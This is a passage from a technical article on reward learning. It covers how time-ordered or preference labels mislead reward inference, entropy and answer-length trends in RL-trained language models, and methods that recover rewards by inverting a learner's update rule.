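Tien and colleagues also ran controlled tests of what makes a fit go wrong, again using labels based on the true return rather than on dates.

In Reacher, one of their tasks, a two-jointed arm must bring its fingertip to a target. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the torques, but the reward network also received the joint angles, the joint speeds and the target's coordinates. Joint speed correlated weakly with reward in the data, and the agent trained on the fitted reward folded its arm and spun. The fitted reward gave this spinning 45.0 points and a competent policy 3.4, while their true returns were −42.7 and −5.6. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant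 inputs, and it fell almost linearly with the number they left in. Removing such inputs did not help in the feeding task, because the misleading input there, the signed distance from spoon to mouth, was one that the true reward uses.

As the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 52,326, success at feeding rose from 5.7% to 60.3%, but success at scratching an itch rose only from zero to 1.3%. Scratching requires the tool to touch the right place, move along the skin and not press too hard, all at once. Performance on scratching improved sharply when Tien and colleagues added an input that recorded whether the robot had scratched. They suspect that the network misses a combination of many variables that matters only at certain moments, and instead learns a few variables that are related to reward throughout a run. Trends during training are simple, persistent relations of this kind.

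Tien and colleagues also simulated a person who makes mistakes as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Under 3% of the labels were wrong, and the rewards fitted to them ordered unseen pairs at least as accurately as rewards fitted to perfect labels, but agents trained on the rewards from the imperfect labels did far worse. To see why, the researchers used EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions over a chosen range of situations. The table gives the distances from the true reward in the feeding task.

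| Situations compared | Fitted to perfect labels | Fitted to labels with mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the reward network's training data | 0.165 | 0.136 |
| Those that agents reached in later training | 0.130 | 0.164 |

The reward inferred from faulty labels looked closer to the true reward wherever the observer had data, but was further from it where the new agent ended up.

Hiding part of the state from the reward network hurt performance even more. When the network received information about what happened to the food, the agent fed the person in 97.3% of runs. Without this information, the agent brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in only 4.0% of runs. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.0% of runs without this information, so the information was needed to infer the reward but not to do the task. T-REX similarly lacks information about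 torques in the running tasks, which is one reason the added penalty matters.

On Reacher, Tien and colleagues found that the noisy expert runs used in these datasets gave similar or better results than a real learner's checkpoints. HalfCheetah was an exception to the general pattern of failure. With 780 comparisons, the fitted reward scored a poor policy above a good one, but with 52,326 it scored the good one far higher, at 816.0 against 190.6. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the task, whose true reward is almost entirely forward speed, one of the network's inputs. Time labels also had their greatest success on HalfCheetah, so that success may not carry over to tasks with a more complicated reward.

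In later work, *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) used six small grid worlds deliberately designed with misleading features. In three of them the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and calms when it stops. An agent that goes straight to the goal and stops has calm water there, so a network may learn to reward calm water, which the agent can get by standing still anywhere. The recordings came from three snapshots of a learner (nearly random, intermediate and expert), though the labels were again preferences. Standard preference learning failed in 6 of 25 runs. On a grid with a row of lava, it needed ten times as many labelled pairs as a more selective method to give equally consistent results. Ordering the three snapshots by date would probably have produced many of the same labels, and the same confusion.

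### Why language models become more certain

Falling entropy is a very regular trend in language models. Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are, and is zero when the model is certain. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models from four families on mathematics and code, rewarding verified answers. Entropy fell steadily towards zero in every run, while accuracy rose and then levelled off. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. A practical guide, *What Broke & Why* (2026), records a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

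Cui and colleagues found that a simple curve relates accuracy $R$ to entropy $H$ throughout a run:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. For an observer with time labels this is bad news. When $a$ is positive, accuracy rises exactly when entropy falls, so the two put the checkpoints in the same order. To the extent that the curve holds, no number of extra checkpoints from the same run can separate a reward for being right from a reward for being certain.

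A reward for certainty is also plausible. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) describes training in which the only reward is low entropy, with no correct answers supplied. Like training that rewards correct answers, this makes the model more certain and can make it more accurate.

Part of the fall in entropy does come from the task. Write $A(a)$ for the advantage of a token $a$, meaning how much better than average the reward is when the model chooses it, and $L(a)$ for how far its log-probability lies above the average. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, show that under simplifying assumptions a small training step changes the entropy by an amount proportional to

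$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[A(a)\,L(a)\,\pi(a)\big].$$

Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, for an entropy of 0.33. If the likely token is right and training raises it to 0.95, the entropy falls to 0.20. If the unlikely token is right and training raises it to 0.2, the entropy rises to 0.50. When the model's likely tokens are usually right, the first case is more common, so rewarding correct answers lowers entropy. Even this effect depends on how often those tokens were right at the start, as well as on the reward.

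The rest comes from the training algorithm, and clipping is the best-studied cause. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) splits the change in entropy into a term for the reward and one for each clipping limit. The upper limit on a token's probability lowers entropy, and the lower limit raises it. These effects hold for language models because the models put most of their probability on a few tokens. With random rewards, the reward term vanishes, but clipping can still change the entropy.

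In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) separated these effects by training one Qwen model on one set of mathematics problems and varying only the clipping. With the usual limits of 20% in each direction, entropy collapsed. With no clipping it fell less, which suggests that the reward lowers entropy by itself and that the usual clipping adds to the fall. When they raised the upper limit to 28%, entropy rose during training. Making more updates from each batch of answers sped up the change, whether entropy was rising or falling.

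In another run, Jin and colleagues held entropy near its starting level with an adaptive bonus. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME questions kept rising and overtook that of the model without the bonus. So the curve that Cui and colleagues found describes runs in which nobody intervenes, and entropy need not fall for accuracy to rise. Across seven benchmarks, Jin and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between entropy and average accuracy on only one, a coding test, although the training data were all mathematics.

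The number format can also make entropy fall faster. Common training software rounds the logarithms of the probabilities to 16 bits before it computes the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. Petrenko and colleagues prove that this rounding biases the ratio upwards on average. As a result, tokens whose probability is rising hit the upper limit too early, and tokens whose probability is falling hit the lower limit too late. In *UloRL* (2025), entropy fell gradually in all three baseline models, but rose when training skipped those tokens in correct answers that the model already predicted with near certainty.

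A reward model usually takes answers as input, not their probabilities, so a time-ordered fit cannot reward low entropy directly. But the fitted score approaches the log density ratio, and when a model sharpens, this ratio is highest for answers that it already tended to give. The fit would therefore reward typical answers along with correct ones. Jin and colleagues found that after training, their model was more confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones, and that the gap in confidence between the two had narrowed, so a common mistake might earn a fairly high score. In the run with the raised upper limit, the same fit would tend to favour unusual answers, although the reward for correctness had not changed.

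### Why answers get longer

Answer length has misled people as well as reward models. R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave steadily longer answers as it trained, and many readers took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) traced part of the growth to the GRPO loss, which divides by answer length.

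GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the loss by the number of tokens in the answer. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token receives a push of −0.01 when the answer is 100 tokens long, but only −0.001 when it is 1,000 tokens long. GRPO therefore penalizes each token of a long wrong answer less, and wrong answers tend to lengthen. The effect is reversed for correct answers, because GRPO reinforces each token of a short one more strongly. The reward function ignores length, so it is not the source of these effects.

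Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with another that weights questions by difficulty, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained the same small Qwen model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. In both runs the answers grew longer as the reward rose, so some of the growth does not depend on the division and may come from the task. Once progress slowed, answers kept getting longer under GRPO, but under Dr. GRPO their growth was limited and wrong answers were much shorter. The formula for PPO contains no such division, but Liu and colleagues found it in the code of all five open-source PPO implementations they checked.

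Other experiments support this mechanism. In *RL in Name Only* (2025), training on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than training on correct answers alone. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that a Qwen3 model's wrong answers under GRPO were longer than its correct ones. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) explains that a harder training set produces more wrong answers and so pushes length up until the model can solve most of the questions.

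A different algorithm can reverse the trend. GSPO, a relative of GRPO, clips whole answers instead of single tokens. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), this clips far more tokens and lets correct answers dominate each update. The division by length favours shorter correct answers, so the model's answers keep getting shorter.

The table sets out what an observer might conclude from four such runs. The engineers reward correct answers in all of them.

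| Training setting | Trend | What a time-ordered fit would tend to favour, besides correctness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the usual clipping limits | Entropy falls | Answers the model already tended to give |
| GRPO with a higher upper limit | Entropy rises | Answers the early model seldom gave |
| GRPO with division by answer length | Length keeps growing after the reward levels off | Long answers |
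| GSPO | Length shrinks | Short answers |

T-REX would partly resist the trends in length, because it compares segments of equal length. An auditor of a language model is more likely to compare whole answers, as Bou and colleagues did, which leaves the differences in length intact. The late checkpoints of a GRPO run are the most misleading. Once accuracy has levelled off, correctness no longer distinguishes later answers from earlier ones, but length still does, and much of the extra length is in wrong answers. Each further checkpoint from this period adds to the apparent evidence that length is rewarded. Training a model on the resulting reward would therefore encourage longer wrong answers.

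## What can be recovered if the observer knows how the learner learns?

With some learning rules, a single step of training reveals the true reward up to potential shaping. A learning rule is the formula a learner uses to compute its next policy from its current policy and reward. If the observer knows the formula and sees both policies, the reward is the only unknown, and each probability in the new policy gives an equation for it. A time label gives only the inequality that the later policy has the higher return.

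Knowing the learning rule also helps the observer interpret misleading trends. For example, an observer whose model of the learner includes GRPO's division by answer length expects answers to get longer, and doesn't need a reward for length to explain it. But the observer has to know far more than the date of each recording, often including how the environment responds to each action.

### Potential shaping

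Even with the right rule, the observer cannot tell a reward from its shaped versions. If $\Phi(s)$ is the potential of state $s$, which can be any number, potential shaping replaces the reward $r(s,a,s')$ for a step from $s$ to $s'$ with

$$r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the robot steps from a spot with potential 0 to a spot with potential 10 and then back again. The first step gains 9 points. The second loses 10, which discounting shrinks to 9, so the round trip earns nothing. Along any endless run the changes cancel in the same way, except for the potential of the first state. All runs from that state lose the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

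A single new policy can at best determine the reward up to potential shaping. For example, an environment with 100 states and four actions has 400 unknown rewards, one for each action in each state. A policy has 400 probabilities, but the four in each state must sum to one, so only 300 are independent. This leaves the observer 100 equations short, one for each potential the observer is free to choose.

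### Inverting one step of learning

Jacq and colleagues reach this limit by assuming that the learner makes soft policy improvements. Such a learner earns a bonus for acting unpredictably, equal to a fixed weight $\alpha$ times the entropy of its choice of action at each step. Let $Q_1(s,a)$ be the expected discounted total from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the present policy $\pi_1$, with the later bonuses included. The next policy is

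$$\pi_2(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q_1(s,a)/\alpha}}{Z(s)},$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities in each state sum to one. The new policy depends on the old one only through $Q_1$.

The inversion takes a few lines. Taking logarithms gives $Q_1(s,a) = \alpha \ln \pi_2(a \mid s) + \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi(s)$ stands for $\alpha \ln Z(s)$. But $Q_1(s,a)$ is also the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state, and the value of a state $s'$ under $\pi_1$ is the average of $Q_1(s',a') - \alpha \ln \pi_1(a' \mid s')$ over the actions $a'$ that $\pi_1$ takes there. Substituting the first expression into the second turns this average into $\Phi(s')$ minus $\alpha$ times a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Rearranging gives

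$$\alpha \ln \pi_2(a \mid s) + \alpha\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1(\cdot \mid s') \,\|\, \pi_2(\cdot \mid s'))\big] = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s).$$

An observer who knows $\alpha$, $\gamma$, the transition probabilities and the two policies can calculate everything on the left-hand side. The right-hand side is the true reward with potential shaping. The observer can find the optimal policy without knowing $\Phi$.

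Jacq and colleagues tested the formula on a small grid where the agent must reach a goal in one corner. The learner began with random moves and made one soft improvement, which raised its score from −19.7 to 0.72. An agent trained on the reward recovered from those two policies scored 5.68, the highest score possible. The true reward depends only on the state, and when they searched for a reward of that kind, they recovered the original up to a small constant. They designed the grid so that agents avoid the middle square because of how movement works there, not because of its reward. A state-based reward fitted to time labels would probably penalise that square, since a learner visits it less as it improves.

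The observer usually sees recordings rather than the policies themselves, so the practical version of the method first estimates each policy from the actions in its recording. It then searches for a single reward that fits every step of training, allowing each step its own potential. The table shows results on the same grid, with 1,000 recorded actions from each policy.

| Learner's algorithm | Steps of training observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
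|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random mixtures of the uniform and optimal policies | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer assumed soft policy improvement throughout, with $\alpha$ set to 0.7 although its true value was 0.3. The wrong value does little harm because $\alpha$ multiplies both terms of the formula, so it mainly rescales the reward. The observer scored well in the last row even though the learner followed no rule, but every mixture included the optimal policy, so the data pointed towards it.

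In four simulated robot tasks, the learner used PPO, which doesn't make exact soft improvements. On a scale where the first observed policy scores 0 and the last scores 1, the observer scored 1.54 on Reacher, 1.53 on Ant and 1.40 on HalfCheetah, but −0.99 on Hopper. Imitation explains part of the successes, because the search for a reward started from one that favoured the learner's last recorded actions, and the observer's new agent started as a copy of the learner's last policy. But copying alone can't explain scores well above 1. On Hopper, Jacq and colleagues suspect that the robot fell so often early in training that the observer mistook lying on the ground for something rewarding.

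### When does the density ratio give the true reward?

With unlimited data from two checkpoints, the Bradley–Terry fit to time labels returns the log density ratio, which for a single action is $\ln(\pi_2/\pi_1)$. For one kind of learner this is nearly the right answer. Suppose the learner multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows with its value, so that $\pi_2(a \mid s)$ is proportional to $\pi_1(a \mid s)\,e^{\eta Q_1(s,a)}$. Here $\eta$ is a step size and $Q_1$ contains no entropy bonus. Let $V_1(s)$ be the average of $Q_1(s,a)$ over the actions of $\pi_1$. When $\eta$ is small,

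$$\ln \frac{\pi_2(a \mid s)}{\pi_1(a \mid s)} \approx \eta\,\big(Q_1(s,a) - V_1(s)\big) = \eta\,\big(r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V_1(s')] - V_1(s)\big).$$

The last bracket is the true reward shaped by the potential $V_1$. Time labels from two close checkpoints of such a learner would therefore identify the true reward, given enough data and a reward model that takes actions as input. The approximation gets worse as $\eta$ grows. The next term is $-\eta^2/2$ times the variance of $Q_1$ across the actions in state $s$, which penalizes states where the choice of action matters a lot. Shaping can't absorb this penalty, because nothing at the next step cancels it.

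For a learner that makes soft policy improvements, the density ratio is wrong at any step size. The inversion formula starts from $\ln \pi_2$, but the density ratio subtracts $\ln \pi_1$ from it, which lowers the scores of actions the learner already took often. This is harmless if $\pi_1$ is uniform, because the same amount is subtracted for every action, but later in training it can reverse the result.

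In the earlier bandit, the probabilities of the three actions went from (0.98, 0.019, 0.001) to (0.99, 0.006, 0.004). If the learner made a soft policy improvement with $\alpha = 1$, the first action is worth 5.1 points more than the second and 5.5 more than the third. If it multiplied its probabilities with $\eta = 1$, the third action is worth 1.4 points more than the first. Each answer is correct for its own kind of learner, so the two policies alone can't show which action earns more. A learner that multiplies its probabilities this way would keep roughly quadrupling the odds of the third action at every step, and by the sixth step it would choose the third action more often than the first action.

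### Learners that follow the gradient

Many reinforcement learning algorithms adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. Ramponi and colleagues built their method, LOGEL, on this rule. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights $w$. If $\theta_t$ holds the policy's parameters at step $t$ and $\beta_t$ is the learning rate, then

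$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \beta_t\, G_t\, w.$$

The matrix $G_t$ has a row for each parameter and a column for each feature. Each entry is the rate at which that feature's expected total changes as that parameter increases.

Suppose the robot that has to reach a mark on the floor has a policy with two parameters. Raising the first by one unit would add 0.4 to the success rate and 2 low-effort steps, while raising the second by one unit would add 0.1 to the success rate and 10 low-effort steps. The table shows one training step with a learning rate of 0.01 under three possible rewards, each written as a weight on success and a weight on low-effort steps.

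| Weights | Change in first parameter | Change in second parameter | Change in success rate | Change in low-effort steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.0017 | 0.018 |
| (0, 1) | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.0180 | 1.040 |
| (−9, 1) | −0.016 | 0.091 | 0.0027 | 0.878 |

Success and low effort both rise in every row, even when the reward penalises success, so an observer can't tell these rewards apart from the time labels. But the parameters move in three different directions, and an observer who sees them move can solve two equations for the two weights.

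With real data there are more equations than unknowns, and they don't agree exactly. LOGEL picks the weights with the smallest total squared error,

$$\hat w = \Big(\sum_t \beta_t^2\, G_t^\top G_t\Big)^{-1} \sum_t \beta_t\, G_t^\top (\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t).$$

The inverse exists only if no combination of features leaves the gradient at zero throughout. If the robot's second parameter added 0.1 to the success rate and 0.5 low-effort steps, both parameters would change the two features in the same proportion, and the data would determine only the sum $w_1 + 5w_2$. The condition also fails if some combination of the features amounts to potential shaping, because shaping never changes the gradient.

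Unlike time labels and soft policy improvement, LOGEL doesn't require the learner to improve. The true reward still satisfies the equation even when a gradient step is too long and lowers the return.

Ramponi and colleagues bound the error in the weights when the observer has to estimate $G_t$ from $n$ trajectories at each of $m$ steps. For $d$ parameters and $q$ features, the bound is proportional to

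$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{dq}{n}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log dq}{m}} + \sqrt{dq}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is small if some combination of features barely affects the gradient. Features that rise together because they respond alike to every parameter make $\lambda$ small, so a weaker version of the problem with steady trends returns here. More steps of training reduce only the first term in the bracket. The second shrinks only with more recordings from each policy, although it caused no visible harm in their grid experiment, where the observer had five short trajectories from each policy.

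LOGEL also recovered the reward weights of grid learners that used four different algorithms, with their policies estimated from recordings. Three of these learners didn't follow the gradient. The method of Jacq and colleagues failed to recover the weights of the one that did, and needed more steps than LOGEL for two of the others. These tests measured the policies' returns under the learner's own weights. A separate test with known policy parameters also measured the distance between the true and recovered weights.

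On Hopper, where the earlier method had failed, LOGEL found a good reward, but its task was easier. Its reward could use only two features, the distance moved since the last step and the squared size of the action, while the other method had to fit a neural network. A reward built from those two features could not reward lying on the ground. LOGEL also found a good reward on Reacher, but the new agent learned more slowly from it.

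The observer rarely sees a learner's parameters, and estimating them is hard when each policy produces just one short recording before it changes. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, pool neighbouring recordings and treat them as if a single policy had produced them. They then train a neural network to predict the rewards that would explain the change from one pooled policy to the next. The method requires a small learning rate that the observer knows.

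The learner crossed a 7-by-7 grid in 5,000 runs of 15 steps, grouped into 333 bundles of 15 runs. A new agent trained on the recovered reward earned 57.8 on average, against 57.5 for one trained on the true reward. The first 50 bundles were enough to show the rough shape of the reward. Estimates varied most for squares that the learner seldom visited.

Larger bundles give more data but mix policies that differ more. Sivakumar and colleagues prove a bound on the pooled policy's error that balances the two effects, but it does not cover error in the reward. It is also very loose for their experiment. With a discount factor of 0.999 and bundles of 15, the bound guarantees nothing unless successive policies differ by less than about 0.00002 in total probability.

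Another weakness of gradient methods is that different networks can produce the same policy but would change differently under the same reward. When Sivakumar and colleagues modelled the learner as having 32 hidden units instead of its actual 16, the new agent's average fell to 46.9, though assuming 8 or 24 units did no harm. The form of the policy can matter much more. Suppose the three-action bandit learner has one parameter per action and sets its probabilities in proportion to the exponentials of the parameters. The gradient for each parameter is the action's probability times its advantage, so a rare action needs a huge reward to become noticeably more common. With a learning rate of 1, the change in probability from 0.001 to 0.004 would imply that the third action is worth about 1,300 points more than the first, compared with 1.4 points when the learner multiplied the probabilities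 directly.

Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, drops the assumption that the reward is a sum of known features. The observer sees the parameters of many gradient learners, each started at random from a known distribution, and estimates gradients from their successive positions. A sampling algorithm then moves through parameter space, following nearby gradient estimates uphill with added random noise. In the long run, it visits each point with a frequency proportional to the exponential of a multiple of the expected return there, so the logarithm of the frequencies gives the return up to scale and an added constant. The observer learns how good each policy is but cannot tell from this which states or actions earn the reward.

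### Learners that choose between slot machines

In a bandit problem, the time at which a learner gives up on an option can reveal how bad the option was. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses between several options, each giving a random reward with a fixed average. The observer sees the choices but not the rewards.

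Successive arm elimination, a common algorithm, tries all the remaining arms in turn and keeps an average reward for each. It drops an arm once its average falls more than two margins of error below the best. The margin shrinks with the number of pulls according to a known formula, so an observer can use the time of the drop to estimate the gap between that arm's average reward and the best arm's. In a run of $T$ rounds, the standard margin after $n$ pulls of an arm is $\sqrt{2\ln T/n}$. If $T$ is 10,000 and the learner drops an arm after 300 pulls, the margin is 0.25 and the gap is about 0.5. If it drops the arm after 1,200 pulls, the gap is about 0.25. Guo and colleagues give a similar estimate for upper-confidence-bound algorithms, which always pull the arm with the highest sum of average and margin.

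The observer can't do much better than this. Guo and colleagues prove that for any method of estimation there are bandits on which the expected error for an arm is at least

$$\frac{1}{16}\min\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}},\,1\right),$$

where $n$ is the expected number of times the learner pulls that arm. Their own estimates come within a logarithmic factor of the bound. An observer who had seen the payments and averaged them would also have an error of about $1/\sqrt n$, so little is lost by seeing only the choices.

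A good learner makes this hard because it soon stops pulling bad arms. With the standard algorithms, $n$ grows only in proportion to $\ln T$. Halving the error takes four times as many pulls, so a run of 10,000 rounds would have to be extended to 10,000 trillion. Rewards are easier to estimate from learners that explore more than they need to. Guo and colleagues used a learner with extra exploration in a simulation based on battery-charging experiments, where the arms were 20 charging protocols and the reward was battery life. The estimates improved as the run lengthened.

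Some learners reveal almost nothing about their rewards, even to an observer who knows their learning rule exactly. An explore-then-commit learner pulls arms at random for a fixed period and then sticks with the arm that did best. Its choices show which arm did best, but it explores for the same length of time whether the other arms were slightly worse or much worse.

All these estimates concern the arms' true rewards. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover what the learner believes those rewards are. The learner acts on these beliefs, which can be wrong, for instance after a run of bad luck with a good arm.

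They consider learners that choose at random but favour arms they believe to be good. For each arm $a$ the learner holds an estimated average $\mu_a$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_a$, and pulls the arm with probability

$$q_a = v\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \kappa}{\sigma_a}\right),$$

where $v$ is a known increasing function and $\kappa$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The uncertainties depend on how often the learner has pulled each arm, not on the payments, so an observer who knows the learner's initial uncertainty and the noise in the payments can calculate them. Inverting $v$ gives $\mu_a = \sigma_a v^{-1}(q_a) + \kappa$. The unknown $\kappa$ cancels when the observer subtracts one arm's estimate from another's, which leaves the gap that the learner believes in.

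The inversion gets less reliable as the learner settles on one arm, because a wide range of beliefs then produces nearly identical behaviour. Suppose there are two arms, both with uncertainty 0.2, and $v$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the learner pulls the worse arm 10% of the time, it believes the gap between the arms is 0.51, and an observer who estimates 11% infers a gap of 0.49. If the true figure is 1% and the observer estimates 2%, the inferred gap is 0.82 instead of 0.93, so the same error of one percentage point changes the result about five times as much.

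Petriconi and colleagues therefore invert only rounds in which the learner pulls a less favoured arm and both that arm and the favourite are reasonably likely to be chosen. Such rounds become rare as learning proceeds. Their main measure of error divides the total error in these rounds by the number of all rounds. It falls towards zero late in a run largely because few rounds still count, while the average error in the rounds that do count levels off.

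The observer must also estimate the learner's choice probabilities, which is hard because each round shows only one choice. One solution is to have the learner update its policy only between batches of rounds, so that the probabilities stay fixed within each batch. With four arms and 20,000 rounds in batches of 500, the bound Petriconi and colleagues prove puts every estimate within about 9 percentage points of the true probability, with 95% confidence. Batches of 2,000 reduce the margin to about 4 points, but the learner then updates only ten times.

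### The cost of assuming the wrong rule

A wrong learning rule can mislead even an observer with unlimited data. Skalse and Abate call an assumed model robust to a particular error if an observer who uses the model despite that error still infers only rewards equivalent to the true one. Their theorems concern experts with fixed policies, but the definition applies equally to learners. Skalse and Abate find that the standard models of experts are robust to some kinds of error, but that even a mild mistake about the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

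The same thing can happen with soft policy improvement. Suppose the learner discounts by $\gamma$ and the observer assumes $\gamma'$. The observer recovers the correct $Q_1$, up to a potential, but splits it wrongly into immediate reward and future value. Up to potential shaping, the result is

$$r(s,a) - (\gamma' - \gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V_1(s')],$$

where $V_1$ now includes the entropy bonuses. In a long task the values of states can be far larger than any single reward. If one state is worth 100 points more than another, a mistake of 0.01 in the discount factor creates a false difference of one point between the steps that lead to them. That is as much as the walking robot earns for a metre of progress. Wrong transition probabilities have a similar effect, because the observer then subtracts the value of the wrong next states.

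Even a correct inversion may not carry over to a new environment. Skalse and Abate show that the ambiguity left by the standard models of experts is harmless if the new agent works in the environment where the observer collected the data, but can matter elsewhere. With potential shaping, for example, the recovered reward for an action includes the average potential of the states that action led to in the original environment. If the floor becomes slippery, the action's outcomes change, and that average no longer cancels along the robot's path.

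Other mistakes do less harm. Guo and colleagues point out that someone who knows the type of bandit algorithm but not the constants in its margins can still estimate all the gaps up to a common factor. That is enough to tell, for example, that one arm's gap is twice another's. Petriconi and colleagues bound the error when the learner only resembles the assumed one. In simulations, using the wrong function $v$ gave only moderate errors.

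An observer who assumes the wrong learning rule can sometimes detect the mistake by watching a second step. In the environment with 100 states, the first soft policy improvement already determines the reward up to shaping, so the observer can use the 300 independent probabilities in the next policy to test the assumed rule. In the zero-reward bandit, a learner that only sharpens its policy, squaring the probabilities at each step, keeps changing. Soft policy improvement in a bandit reaches its final policy in one step and then stays there, so the observer can reject that rule.

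The test is weaker if the observer doesn't know the step sizes. A rule that multiplies probabilities by $e^{\eta Q_1}$ fits the sharpening learner perfectly if $\eta$ doubles at every step. The observer would then infer the same false preference as from time labels. With a constant $\eta$, this rule would fail the test at the second step, so the observer needs a record of the step sizes or another reason to believe they were constant.

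## What further data can separate the true reward from a steady trend?

An observer can rule out a steady trend with any comparison in which the trend and the true reward move in opposite directions. A single improving sequence may not contain such a comparison, in which case the observer needs one from elsewhere or an independent measure of how good each checkpoint was.

### A learner with the opposite trend

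In the four-checkpoint example, success and low-effort steps both rose at every checkpoint. Suppose a second robot has the same reward but starts out barely moving. It has to exert itself to reach the mark, so between two of its checkpoints the success rate rises by 0.1 while the number of low-effort steps falls by 2. The later checkpoint has the higher return only if

$$0.1\,w_1 - 2\,w_2 > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad w_1 > 20\,w_2.$$

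This inequality rules out the weights (−9, 1) and the reward that counts only low effort. The wedge of feasible rewards now runs from (30, −1) to (20, 1) instead of to (−10, 1).

| Weights | Change in the second robot's return | Return from always reaching the mark, minus return from lying still |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | −2 | −27 |
| (−9, 1) | −2.9 | −36 |
| (22, 1) | 0.2 | −5 |

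The last row shows a wrong reward that the data do not rule out. Under (22, 1), a success is worth 22 low-effort steps, but a robot gains 27 by lying still, so a robot trained on this reward would lie down. To rule out all such rewards, the observer would need a learner that gave up at least 2.7 low-effort steps for each 0.1 of success.

Even so, the extra pair changes the maximum-margin weights that a fitting program returns from (0.033, 0.330) to (8, −0.1), so a robot trained on the new weights would walk to the mark. It would still do so if the observer counted low-effort steps in hundreds, a change of units that altered the result before the pair was added.

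A second learner requires another training run, and the observer has to know that both learners had the same reward. The easiest second learner to get is the same algorithm with a new random seed, but it is often the least useful. A new seed changes which runs happen to go well, but not the physics that makes a practised gait less wasteful. If both statistics rise in all of 50 seeds, every positive weighting of them could still be the true reward.

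Even a different model may share the trend, because entropy fell in every language model that Cui and colleagues trained. Changing the algorithm's settings can work better. Jin and colleagues made entropy rise by raising one clipping limit, with the same model and reward. An observer with one run where entropy fell and one where it rose could rule out the possibility that the reward was for certainty alone.

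### Comparisons within one checkpoint

A judge can also compare two recordings from the same checkpoint and say which is better. A statistic then gets no credit just for having grown during training. It can still mislead if it is correlated with success within the checkpoint, for instance if the runs that reach the mark are also the smoothest. The useful pairs are therefore those in which the statistic and success conflict. Suppose one run from checkpoint 3 reaches the mark with 10 low-effort steps, and another misses it with 40. If the judge prefers the run that reached the mark, then $w_1 > 30\,w_2$. Together with the original time labels, this preference leaves only rewards under which the robot should walk.

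Finding a judge is difficult because someone who compares videos of the robot may not value what the engineers rewarded. To reveal the true reward, the judge must know it or have access to the program that computes it, and an auditor with that access could read the scores directly.

In *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026) work out how many comparisons a judge would have to make before one can find a reward that accounts for the judge's answers on all possible pairs of trajectories. There are $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps in a trajectory, and each combination of state, action and step has its own unknown reward. The table gives their worst-case lower bounds, with an example of 100 states, four actions and 50 steps.

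| What the judge provides | Comparisons needed | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The better trajectory, with all pairs chosen in advance | $HSA(SA-1)/2$ | 3,990,000 |
| The better trajectory, with each pair chosen after the previous answers | On the order of $HSA\log_2(SA)$ | About 173,000 |
| The exact Bradley–Terry probability that each trajectory wins | $H(SA-1)$ | 19,950 |

Choosing each pair based on earlier answers reduces the number of comparisons because it turns the problem into sorting. If action A beats B and B beats C, nobody has to compare A with C. The robot example needs far fewer comparisons because its reward has only two unknown weights.

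Drago and colleagues prove that when the judge never errs, stopping just one necessary comparison short can, in some tasks, produce the largest possible error in the reward. This is because the missing comparison could favor either trajectory, and all the reward might lie on one of them.

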